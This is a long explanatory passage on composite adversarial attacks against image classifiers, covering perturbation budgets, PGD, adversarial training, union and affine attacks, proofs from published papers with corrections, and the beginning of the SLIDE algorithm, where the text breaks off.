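# Composite adversarial attacks that combine several perturbation types in one input

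## What is a composite adversarial attack, and what does one need to know first?

A composite adversarial attack changes one input in several ways at once so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. Most of the research concerns photographs and image classifiers. For example, an attacker might take a photograph of a warplane, shift its hue, rotate it by a few degrees and then add barely visible noise. A person would still see a warplane, slightly tilted and in odd colours. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar example that also changes the saturation. The classifier in that example names the wrong object, even though its developers had trained it to withstand faint noise.

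A perturbation type is a family of allowed changes to an input, such as hue shifts, rotations or noise. Each type has a perturbation set (the changes that the rules allow) and a budget (the number or interval that limits them, such as 10 degrees either way). An attack is composite if it applies two or more types to the same input, and the attack order is the sequence in which it applies them.

### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

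A computer represents an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue). CIFAR-10 is a standard test collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. A further step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

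The loss measures how badly the classifier does on one labelled image. It is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.30 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the loss over many images, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

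*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. Let x be an image that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. Then z is an adversarial example if it is a valid image, its distance from x is at most the budget ε, and the classifier gives its highest score at z to a class other than c.

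The distance is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out that images close together in the usual distances look alike, but that images can also look alike when they are far apart. Attacks that rotate an image or change its colours exploit this.

### Three ways to measure noise

The usual distances are norms of the difference between the two images. Suppose an image has only four pixel values and the attacker changes them by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0.

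- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.04.

The kind of noise that fits the budget depends on the norm. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 4 steps on the common pixel scale of 0 to 255. Doing so to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gives an L1 size of about 48, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses 4/255 as its L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 and 2000/255, or about 7.8, as its L1 budget, so the full L-infinity noise is about six times the L1 limit. Changing one value from 0 to 1 has an L1 size of only 1 but is about 64 times too large for the L-infinity budget. Each budget therefore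 allows noise that the other rules out, and a model that withstands one kind may well fail on the other.

### Rotations, translations and changes of colour

RT stands for small rotations and translations (shifts) of an image. These changes look small to a person but can change pixel values a lot. For example, if an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, a person sees the same stripes. But every pixel has switched between 0 and 1, which is the largest possible L-infinity distance.

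Three numbers describe an RT attack: an angle θ and two shifts, δu and δv. Measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at position (u, v) moves to

(u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu, u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv).

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Within those limits, they tried every combination on a grid of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes.

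A semantic perturbation is a change of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast or rotation that leaves the content recognisable but may alter pixel values by a large amount. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, and saturation is its vividness, with grey at zero. Changes to brightness and contrast act directly on the pixel values. *CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark and demonstration of composite attacks, gives examples from photography, where adjusting the aperture changes the brightness and a filter over the lens changes hue and saturation. Hosseini and Poovendran showed in 2018 that random shifts of hue and saturation alone could cut a network's accuracy by up to 88%.

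Hsiung and colleagues use the following budgets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they halve the noise budget to 4/255 and keep the rest.

| Perturbation type | What the attacker does | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | adds one angle to the hue of every pixel | −π to π |
| Saturation | multiplies every pixel's saturation by one factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | adds one number to all pixel values | −0.2 to 0.2 |
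| Contrast | multiplies all pixel values by one factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turns the image about its centre | −10° to 10° |
| L-infinity noise | adds a separate small number to each pixel value | 8/255 |

These budgets allow very different changes in pixel values. A brightness change of 0.2 moves every value by 51/255, more than six times the limit for the noise, and the hue interval covers the whole colour wheel. But the attacker sets only one number for each semantic change and can tune 3,072 numbers independently for the noise.

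### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common way to find adversarial noise. It assumes a white-box attacker, one with full access to the model. For an L-infinity budget, it works in three steps.

1. Choose a starting image, either the original or a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
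3. Project the result back into the budget: wherever a value has strayed too far from the original, reset it to the limit. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α·sign(∇L)], where Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step α is 2. If the gradient is positive at every step, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps, and the projection then cancels any further increase.

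In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for treating PGD as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that other gradient-based attackers would not do much better. The evidence is experimental, and they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still presents PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for L-infinity robustness.

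The argument does not apply to rotation and translation (RT). Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss, as a function of angle and shift, has many local maxima where a gradient method gets stuck. Exhaustive grid search did much better, and it is feasible because RT has only three parameters. A composite attack that includes both noise and rotation therefore combines parts that need different search methods.

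### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training teaches a model on attacked images instead of clean ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, S for the perturbation set, δ for the change to the image x, and y for the correct label. The inner maximisation is an attack, for which they use PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within S succeeds. The guarantee does not cover changes outside S, so the choice of S matters a great deal for composite attacks. Generalized adversarial training, which a later section covers, includes composite changes in the inner maximisation.

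Robustness usually costs accuracy on unaltered images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts: the images it already gets wrong, and the images it gets right that lie within the budget of a decision boundary, where a small push changes the answer. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

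loss on the clean image + β × (largest difference between the model's outputs on the clean and the attacked image).

Only the clean-image term uses the correct label. The term that β multiplies penalizes differences between the model's outputs on the two images. Zhang and colleagues wrote this weight as 1/λ and set it to 1 and 6 in their main experiments; later papers call it β. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. This weight is unrelated to the β in the affine attack, a composite attack that splits one budget between two perturbation types, where β is a share between 0 and 1.

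### Robust accuracy, and how it can mislead

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack could lower the figure. One of the TRADES models scored 56.61% against PGD with 20 steps and 56.43% against PGD with 1,000. The extra steps made little difference for that model, but for other models the initial figure has been far too high.

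A frequent cause is gradient masking, where the model's gradients are not useful, so PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six completely and one partially. The warning signs they listed include an attacker without access to the model doing better than one with access, a single large step working better than many small ones, and a larger perturbation budget not making the attack succeed more often.

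Training against several perturbation types can by itself cause gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on a black background. Its first layer learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Since most pixels are zero, small changes to them had no effect and the gradient there was zero. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but PGD had no gradient to follow. Although the model looked robust to PGD, attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%.

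Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such errors rarer. They traced many PGD failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient all but vanishes when a model is extremely confident. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss;
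- Auto-PGD on a loss that does not change when the model's scores are all scaled up or down;
- FAB, another gradient-based attack;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and only queries the model.

On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. But it searches only within a norm budget, so high robust accuracy under AutoAttack is no evidence that a model is robust to rotated or recoloured images.

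### One perturbation type at a time, or several in the same image

Developers often test a model against noise and rotations separately and report both results. A stricter test is the union attack, in which the attacker tries each type of perturbation on each image and keeps the most damaging one. Each image in a union attack is still either noisy or rotated, whereas a composite attack can make it both.

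Every interval in the table above includes a setting that changes nothing (0 where the attacker adds, 1 where the attacker multiplies). An attacker with all those budgets can therefore reproduce any single-type attack, and can also reach images that no single type produces. A model must withstand each type separately to withstand the mixture, but that is not guaranteed to be enough. Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to noise and robustness to RT were largely independent, and that combining noise and RT had a cumulative effect on accuracy. The next section gives formal definitions of the union, affine and full-budget attacks and the conditions under which mixing provably helps.

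Tramèr and Boneh note that combining specialised models may not solve the problem either, since an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. *TaFD* (2026), which proposes a defence against mixed kinds of attack, attributes the difficulty to training goals that conflict because resisting noise requires stability against fine local changes, while resisting semantic attacks requires insensitivity to large changes across the whole image. In face recognition, *StyleAT* (2026) reports that a defence trained only on pixel-level attacks improved accuracy by 12.9% against the DiffPrivate attack but reduced it by up to 6% against BoundStyle, which makes large, smooth changes to the image.

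### A short chronology

Attacks that combine spatial, colour and noise changes appeared in 2019. In February, *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) combined several types of attack in one image and reported far more misclassifications than single attacks caused at the same perceptual distortion. In June, *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced the colour attack ReColorAdv and combined it with existing attacks. Tramèr and Boneh introduced their affine attack the same year.

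In 2021, researchers began searching for the best combination. Mao and co-authors used a genetic algorithm to choose sequences of attacks. In a workshop paper, *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues had the attacker learn the order as well. That work grew into the composite adversarial attack (CAA), which Hsiung and colleagues published at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2023. The same year, *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* applied evolutionary search to sequences of semantic changes. Composite attacks are still not routine in work on multiple attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), for example, covers 18 semantic attacks alongside norm-bounded noise but lists composite perturbations as a direction for future research.

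## Why can a mixture of perturbations succeed where each one alone fails?

The extra images that a mixture reaches make an attack stronger only if the classifier mislabels some of them. Whether it does depends on how the attacker divides the budgets, how much harm a perturbation still does when its budget shrinks, and the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. Several theorems settle the question for simple models, showing that mixing helps in one setting but not in another.

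### Four sets of reachable images

Suppose the attacker has two types of noise with perturbation sets S₁ and S₂, and adds members of these sets to an image x. The union attack reaches every image of the form

x + r, with r in S₁ or in S₂.

The affine attack of Tramèr and Boneh reaches

x + β·r₁ + (1 − β)·r₂, with r₁ in S₁, r₂ in S₂ and any β from 0 to 1.

Full-budget composition drops the shares and reaches

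x + r₁ + r₂, with r₁ in S₁ and r₂ in S₂.

Halving the angle of a rotation does not halve the change to each pixel, so Tramèr and Boneh scale down the limits on the angle and shift instead. If rotation and translation get the share β, the attacker may rotate by up to 30β degrees, shift by up to 3β pixels, and then add noise with the budget (1 − β)·ε. At β = 1/2 on CIFAR-10, this allows up to 15 degrees, 1.5 pixels and noise of 2/255.

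For RT and noise at full budget, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, define the reachable set as all images z that satisfy

‖z − T(x; θ, δu, δv)‖∞ ≤ ε for some allowed θ, δu and δv.

Here T(x; θ, δu, δv) is the rotated and shifted image, and ‖·‖∞ is the L-infinity norm. The set consists of noise balls, one around each rotated or shifted version of the original. Rowe and colleagues argue that the affine attack restricts the attacker unreasonably, because a person cannot tell a rotated image from the same rotated image with faint noise added. A later section covers whether full budgets make for a fair comparison.

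Hsiung and colleagues use a chain of operations, in which each step works on the output of the step before:

z = Aₙ( … A₂(A₁(x; δ₁); δ₂) … ; δₙ), with each δₖ anywhere in its own interval.

The attacker may also choose the order of the steps. If every step adds noise, a chain reaches the same images as the sum r₁ + r₂. If a step multiplies, the chain can go further. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, and the attacker may add up to 0.2 to change brightness and multiply by up to 1.3 to change contrast. Brightness alone raises the pixel to 0.7 and contrast alone to 0.65. Adding the two separate changes gives 0.85. But applying brightness first and then contrast gives 0.91, because the contrast step also magnifies the added brightness.

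For two types of noise, the union, affine and full-budget sets are nested. The affine set contains the union because an affine attack with β at 0 or 1 is a single-type attack. The full-budget set contains the affine set because shrinking a norm ball keeps it inside the original ball. The full-budget set is in turn contained in the affine set with both budgets doubled, because r₁ + r₂ is twice the even mixture ½r₁ + ½r₂.

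A model's true robust accuracy therefore cannot rise as the attack set grows from the union to the affine set and then to full budgets. Measured accuracy can still rise, because a real attacker may search the larger set badly.

### A linear example

A small linear classifier shows what each attack can do. It has 101 input features. The feature x₀ has a weight of 1, and each of the other hundred features has a weight of 0.01, so the score is

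x₀ + 0.01·(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀).

The classifier labels an input positive when its score is above zero. Suppose a positive input scores 0.3, and the attacker wants to push the score below zero with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and an L1 budget of 0.2.

| Attack | Change to x₀ | Change to each other feature | Drop in score | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise alone | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.1 |
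| L1 noise alone | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Union (either of the above) | −0.1 or −0.2 | −0.1 or 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Affine, β = 1/2 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Full budget | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | −0.1 |

L-infinity noise lowers every feature a little, while L1 noise works best when its whole budget goes to the feature with the largest weight. The affine attack applies both at half strength. The resulting input is outside both budgets, because the change of 0.15 to x₀ is too large for the L-infinity budget and the changes add up to 5.15, far over the L1 budget. The score still falls by exactly 0.2, as it does for every other choice of β. Only the full-budget attack, which applies both perturbations at full strength, changes the model's prediction.

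The same arithmetic applies to any linear classifier. L-infinity noise can lower the score by ε∞ times the sum of the absolute weights, and L1 noise can lower it by ε₁ times the largest absolute weight. The union attack lowers the score by the larger of these two amounts, the affine attack by a weighted average of them, and the full-budget attack by their sum. Using both full budgets therefore changes the outcome only for inputs whose score lies between the larger amount and the sum. In the example, that range is 0.2 to 0.4. If L1 noise could lower the score by only 0.02, the range would shrink to 0.2–0.22 and mixing would hardly matter.

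### Why splitting the budget between two noises gains nothing

Tramèr and Boneh's Claim 3 shows that the affine attack causes exactly as many errors as the union attack for any linear classifier, any data distribution and any two types of Lp noise (L1, L2, L-infinity and the norms between them).

The proof is short. A linear classifier computes w·x + b and looks only at the sign, so a perturbation r matters only through the number w·r. For a mixed perturbation,

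w·(β·r₁ + (1 − β)·r₂) = β·(w·r₁) + (1 − β)·(w·r₂).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers, so it cannot exceed the larger one. Either r₁ or r₂ alone therefore changes the score at least as much as the mixture does.

This argument relies only on the fact that, for noise, a fraction β of the budget allows β times any change that the full budget allows. Changes of brightness and contrast also have this property, as long as no pixel reaches 0 or 1. Rotations and hue shifts don't, because rotating an image by 15 degrees does not produce half the pixel change of rotating it by 30.

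The claim also has a geometrical form. The convex hull of a set is the smallest set that contains it and also contains the straight line between any two of its own points. For two norm balls, the affine set is exactly the convex hull of the union:

- Every affine perturbation β·r₁ + (1 − β)·r₂ lies on the line between r₁ and r₂, so it belongs to the hull.
- Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points from the two balls. Group the points from S₁ and call their total weight β. Their own average lies in S₁, because a ball is convex, and the same holds for the points from S₂. The whole average is therefore β·r₁ + (1 − β)·r₂ for some r₁ in S₁ and r₂ in S₂.

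A linear classifier has a flat boundary with one class on each side. If both perturbation balls around an input lie on the correct side, so does every line segment between them, and therefore their whole convex hull.

### How much larger the hull is than the union

A linear classifier that withstands two types of noise thus gets some protection for free, and one can calculate how much. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, asked how large an L2 ball fits inside the hull of an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball. They assumed that neither ball contains the other, which means ε∞ < ε₁ < d·ε∞ for an input with d features. The radius of the largest L2 ball inside the hull is then

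ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ (for example, 0.5 if the ratio is 2.5). The largest L2 ball inside the union has the radius

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)).

The union formula is the length of the shortest vector that reaches the edge of both balls. One of its entries must reach ε∞ in absolute value, and the absolute values of all entries must add up to ε₁. The shortest such vector spreads the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ evenly over the other d − 1 features. Croce and Hein derived the flat faces that bound the hull. Let k be ε₁/ε∞ rounded down. The vector perpendicular to a face has k entries of size 1/ε₁, one entry of size 1/ε∞ − k/ε₁, and zeros elsewhere. The hull formula is the distance from the centre to a face, which is 1 divided by the length of this vector.

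In the linear example, with budgets of 0.2 and 0.1, the hull contains an L2 ball of radius 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141 and the union one of radius about 0.1005. The gap is wider with realistic budgets, such as Tramèr and Boneh's for CIFAR-10, which give radii of about 0.35 for the hull and 0.14 for the union. The union's radius shrinks as the number of features grows, but the hull's does not depend on the number of features. Croce and Hein calculated that, for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the hull's radius can be up to 5.3 times the union's, and that this ratio is largest when ε₁/ε∞ is near the square root of d.

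*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) applies this geometry by training against only the L1 and L-infinity balls and relying on the hull for robustness to the norms between them. It notes that robustness on the union alone would not guarantee robustness at the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

That reasoning is exact only for linear models. Neural networks are not linear, but many are piecewise linear. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, divides the input space into regions with flat boundaries and is linear within each region.

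Tramèr and Boneh note that their proof of Claim 3 extends to models that are linear within the two balls around each input. For an arbitrary model this condition is slightly too weak, because a mixed perturbation lies outside both balls, where the model may behave differently. The proof needs the model to be linear on the whole convex hull of the two balls. ReLU networks meet this stronger condition automatically because their linear regions are convex, so a region that contains both balls also contains their hull. Croce and Hein's robustness guarantee for ReLU networks relies on this fact, and they add a training penalty that pushes the region boundaries away from the training images.

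Tramèr and Boneh's experiment on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this explanation. Against a network they had trained on L1 and L-infinity noise, the affine attack lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points more than the union attack. They take this as a sign that networks are nearly linear close to the data. But a poor search for the best mixture would have produced the same small gap.

### A non-linear model can lose to a mixture of noises

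Claim 3 fails once the model is non-linear. To show this, Tramèr and Boneh use a toy distribution that Tsipras and co-authors had devised earlier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of features:

- one strong feature x₀, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean y·η and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

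With d = 200 and η = 2/√d ≈ 0.14, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label about 56% of the time, but the sum of all 200 has the same sign as the label about 98% of the time. A classifier can therefore do well on clean inputs using either the strong feature alone or the weak features alone.

L-infinity noise and L1 noise attack different features. L-infinity noise of size 2η shifts every weak feature's mean from y·η to −y·η, so they point to the wrong label, but it barely moves x₀. L1 noise of size 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1 but is too small to shift 200 weak features.

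Tramèr and Boneh prove that, with these budgets, every classifier, linear or not, has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks (their Theorem 1). This is because the attacks produce identical inputs from opposite classes. A positive input after L-infinity noise and a negative input after L1 noise both have a positive strong feature and negative weak ones, so a classifier that labels one correctly must mislabel the other.

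In that case the union attack already defeats every model, so mixing cannot make the attack stronger. Theorem 11 changes the budgets so that the union and mixed attacks differ in strength. The L-infinity budget falls to 1.5η = 3/√d and the L1 budget rises to 3, with d at least 200 and p about 0.977.

The affine attacker uses a third of its L1 budget, a perturbation of size 1, to move x₀ to exactly 0. It uses two thirds of its L-infinity budget, a perturbation of size η, to move the mean of every weak feature to 0. The perturbed input then has the same distribution for both labels, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.

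The union attacker cannot do this, and a suitable non-linear classifier survives many of the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh use

sign( 3·sign(x₀) + (2/√d)·(x₁ + … + x_d) ).

The sign function around x₀ limits the damage L1 noise can do, because however far the attacker pushes x₀, the first term can only change from 3 to −3.

Their error bound of 35% for this classifier contains a small mistake. They assume that an attacker uses 2 of the L1 budget to flip x₀ from 1 to −1, which leaves 1 for the weak features. But only the sign of x₀ matters, so the attacker can push it just below 0 instead. This uses slightly more than 1 and leaves almost 2 for the weak features. At d = 200, the classifier then errs on about 37.5% of inputs.

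A different weight repairs the result. Call the weight on sign(x₀) w, and let X be the weighted sum of the weak features, multiplied by the label so that a positive value is correct. X has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. When x₀ is correct at the start, the classifier survives

- L-infinity noise if X > 6 − w, because this noise lowers X by 6;
- L1 noise if X > w + 4/√d, because this noise turns w into −w and lowers X by up to 4/√d.

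Setting w = 3 − 2/√d, about 2.86, makes both thresholds 3.14. X exceeds 3.14 with probability 66.6%. Multiplying this by 0.977, the probability that x₀ is correct, gives a robust accuracy of 65.1%. The error is 34.9%, so Theorem 11 holds as Tramèr and Boneh stated it.

The successful classifier has to be non-linear. By Claim 3, a linear classifier has the same error on the union as on the affine set, where the error is at least 50%.

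Theorem 11 thus refutes the claim that a model robust to each of two noises must be robust to a split-budget mixture of them. Its impossibility result does not carry over to photographs, though. The affine attack succeeds by erasing all information about the label, so no person could classify the altered inputs either. Composite attacks on images are supposed to leave the content recognisable, and as long as they do, the image still contains the information a better classifier would need.

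### Why noise with rotation is different

Noise combined with RT beats the union attack even against linear models. To prove this, Tramèr and Boneh simplify RT on the same toy distribution by treating the features as points on a grid. The weak features all have the same distribution, so moving them makes no difference on average, and what matters is where the strong feature, x₀, ends up. They therefore model an RT attack as swapping x₀ with the feature at one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions, counting the original one. They also change the strong feature to follow a normal distribution around y, which they describe as a technicality.

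In this setting the union attack is already strong. A classifier that ignores the N positions the swap can affect is protected against RT, but it must rely on weak features that L-infinity noise can reverse. A classifier that relies on x₀ is protected against the noise, but not against a swap that hides x₀ among the other features. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any one classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N (Theorem 2). For N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, they estimate that this average error is at least about 42.5%. Using a separate classifier for each attack can keep the error below 10% on both.

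Theorem 4 shows that the affine attack causes strictly more errors than the union when N is greater than 2 and the classifier is linear, with a positive weight on every feature and the largest weight on the strong feature.

The proof constructs an input that only the affine attack can break. Let D be the largest drop in the score that full-budget noise can cause, and choose an input with these properties:

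1. Its score is 1.1·D.
2. The most harmful swap also lowers the score by exactly D.
3. That swap needs only two positions, the original one and one other.

Noise alone leaves a score of 0.1·D, and so does a swap alone, so the union attack fails. The affine attacker gives RT the share β = 2/N. This shrinks the RT budget from N positions to two, which is still enough for the most harmful swap. The attacker then has the share 1 − 2/N left for noise. The score becomes

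1.1·D − D − (1 − 2/N)·D = −(0.9 − 2/N)·D,

which is negative whenever N is at least 3. For N = 49 the score falls to about −0.86·D.

The attack succeeds because the swap does either all of its harm or none. The attacker cuts the RT budget from 49 positions to two and keeps all of the harm, whereas noise loses harm in exact proportion to its budget. Real rotations could behave similarly. Engstrom and colleagues found many local maxima, so a small rotation may do as much harm as a large one. An attacker who finds such a rotation can use most of the budget for noise.

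Theorem 4 shows that the gap exists but not how large it is. The proof constructs one vulnerable input, and because its inequalities are all strict, nearby inputs are vulnerable too. Together these inputs have positive probability, but it may be tiny. On trained networks the gap was considerable. The affine attack with noise and RT lowered the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 model by almost ten percentage points more than the union attack did.

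### Linear classifiers against full budgets

Rowe and colleagues let the attacker use both budgets in full. They use nearly the same toy distribution, with d features in total, η at least 1/√d and an L-infinity budget of 2η. The strong feature again takes only the values 1 and −1. The attacker may first move it to any of N = d/8 positions, including its current one, and then add the noise. Their Theorem 4.1 states that no linear classifier of the form sign(w·x) has a robust accuracy above 50% in this setting if d is at least 24.

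The proof assumes that a better classifier exists and works out what the best one must look like.

1. It gives no weight to features outside the N reachable positions. Those features are always weak, and the noise makes them point to the wrong label.
2. It gives some weight to every reachable position. Otherwise the attacker would move the strong feature to a position with zero weight.
3. It gives all reachable positions the same weight. Otherwise the attacker would move the strong feature to the position with the smallest weight.

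What remains is the sign of the sum over the N reachable features. Moving the strong feature within these positions does not change the sum, so only the noise matters. When the strong feature is correct, it contributes 1 − 2η after the noise, and each of the other N − 1 features contributes −η on average. The average score is therefore

1 − 2η − (N − 1)·η = 1 − (N + 1)·η.

If this number is zero or negative, the classifier is right at most half the time.

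The stated minimum of 24 features is wrong. Rowe and colleagues reach the correct expression, with N + 1, but a sign error in the next step turns it into N + 3. That makes the attack look stronger than it is. With η = 1/√d and N = d/8, the correct condition is

(d/8 + 1)/√d ≥ 1,

and the smallest multiple of 8 from which it holds is d = 48.

A counterexample shows that d = 24 is not enough. There are then three reachable positions, and when the strong feature is correct, the score of the classifier sign(x₀ + x₁ + x₂) has a mean of 1 − 4/√24 ≈ 0.18 and a standard deviation of √2, which comes from the two weak features. If the strong feature is correct 95% of the time, the classifier's robust accuracy is about 52.9%, which is above the supposed ceiling.

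The theorem holds for d ≥ 48, and a more direct argument confirms this. In that argument, the attacker always moves the strong feature to the reachable position with the smallest weight, c, and uses the noise to shift every feature against the label.

- If c is positive, all N reachable positions have a weight of at least c. The average score is then at most c·(1 − (N + 1)·η) when the strong feature is correct, and lower still when it is wrong. From d = 48 neither number is positive, so the accuracy is at most 50%.
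- If c is zero or negative, the strong feature no longer helps the classifier, because it is correct at least half the time and now has no weight or the wrong sign. The noise has turned the weak features around as well, so the accuracy is again at most 50%.

The correction makes no practical difference for images, which have far more than 48 pixels. The size of the RT budget matters more. On a 32 by 32 grid, d/8 is 128 positions, but shifts of up to three pixels along each axis reach only 49. The result still holds with 49 positions on that grid for η = 1/√d, since (49 + 1)/32 exceeds 1. On a 224 by 224 grid, 49 positions would be far too few for this argument, and d/8 is more than 6,000 positions.

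The theorem also does not isolate the effect of mixing. Tramèr and Boneh's estimate of 42.5% suggests that the union attack alone brings classifiers close to guessing on almost the same distribution. Rowe and colleagues describe their result as evidence that the composite setting is difficult, and they note that deeper networks may do better. Their networks, trained on a mix of noise, RT and composite examples, stayed well above chance against composite attacks on CIFAR-10.

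### From toy distributions to real networks

Tramèr and Boneh hypothesise that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics of the data, which share some properties with the features in their toy distributions. If so, a trained network may depend on many faint cues that small noise can reverse and on a few strong cues that a shift can move out of place. A proof about normal distributions cannot confirm this hypothesis. Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that their toy distributions resemble photographs, and they caution that such results are not evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

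The toy model's assumption that a swap leaves no trace favours the attacker, since a real rotation can leave one. Tramèr and Boneh observe that RT attacks on CIFAR-10 are easy to detect, because rotating or shifting an image leaves black pixels along its edges. A classifier could look for these pixels and send the image to a model specialised for either rotated or noisy images. They point out that this scheme would achieve the best possible average accuracy over the two separate attacks, and that their jointly trained network had not learned anything equivalent. The scheme would not help against a mixture, because an image that is both rotated and noisy would go to the model for rotated images, which has no protection against noise. Their RT-trained network had 0% accuracy against noise on CIFAR-10.

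Other simplifications may favour the defender. A swap moves only one feature, while a real rotation changes almost every pixel and blends neighbouring ones. The theorems also concern only two perturbation types at a time, and none covers hue or saturation. A chain of five semantic changes and noise, such as the one Hsiung and colleagues use, includes steps that multiply one another's effects, as brightness and contrast did in the pixel example. Neither Claim 3 nor Theorem 4 predicts how much an attacker gains from such a chain, so the gain has to be measured by running the attack.

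## How is a composite adversarial example computed?

A composite attack searches a set of images far too large to try every one. Noise and rotations call for different kinds of search, so designing a procedure means choosing how to search for each perturbation and whether to tune the perturbations one after another or together.

Passes through the network are a convenient measure of how much computation an attack needs. A forward pass computes the model's scores for one image. A gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass, which take roughly the same amount of computation, so it counts as two passes.

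### L1 noise with L-infinity noise

A PGD step moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest for its length, and that direction depends on the norm used to measure length. Under the L-infinity norm, every pixel value moves by the same amount, while under the L1 norm, only the pixel value with the largest gradient moves. For example, if the gradient for five pixel values is (0.9, −0.5, 0.4, 0.1, −0.05), an L-infinity step of size α is (α, −α, α, α, −α), and an L1 step of size γ is (γ, 0, 0, 0, 0).

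Plain L1 PGD is very slow because each step changes at most one pixel value. No value can change by more than 1, so an attacker must change at least eight values to use the full L1 budget of about 7.8 on CIFAR-10. Ten steps change at most ten of the image's 3,072 values.

Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed the Sparse L1 Descent attack, or SLIDE, which changes many values per step. It repeats four operations on the perturbation r:

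1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + r.
2. Find the q-th percentile of the absolute gradient values. Build a vector e that holds the sign of the gradient wherever the gradient reaches this percentile, and 0 elsewhere.
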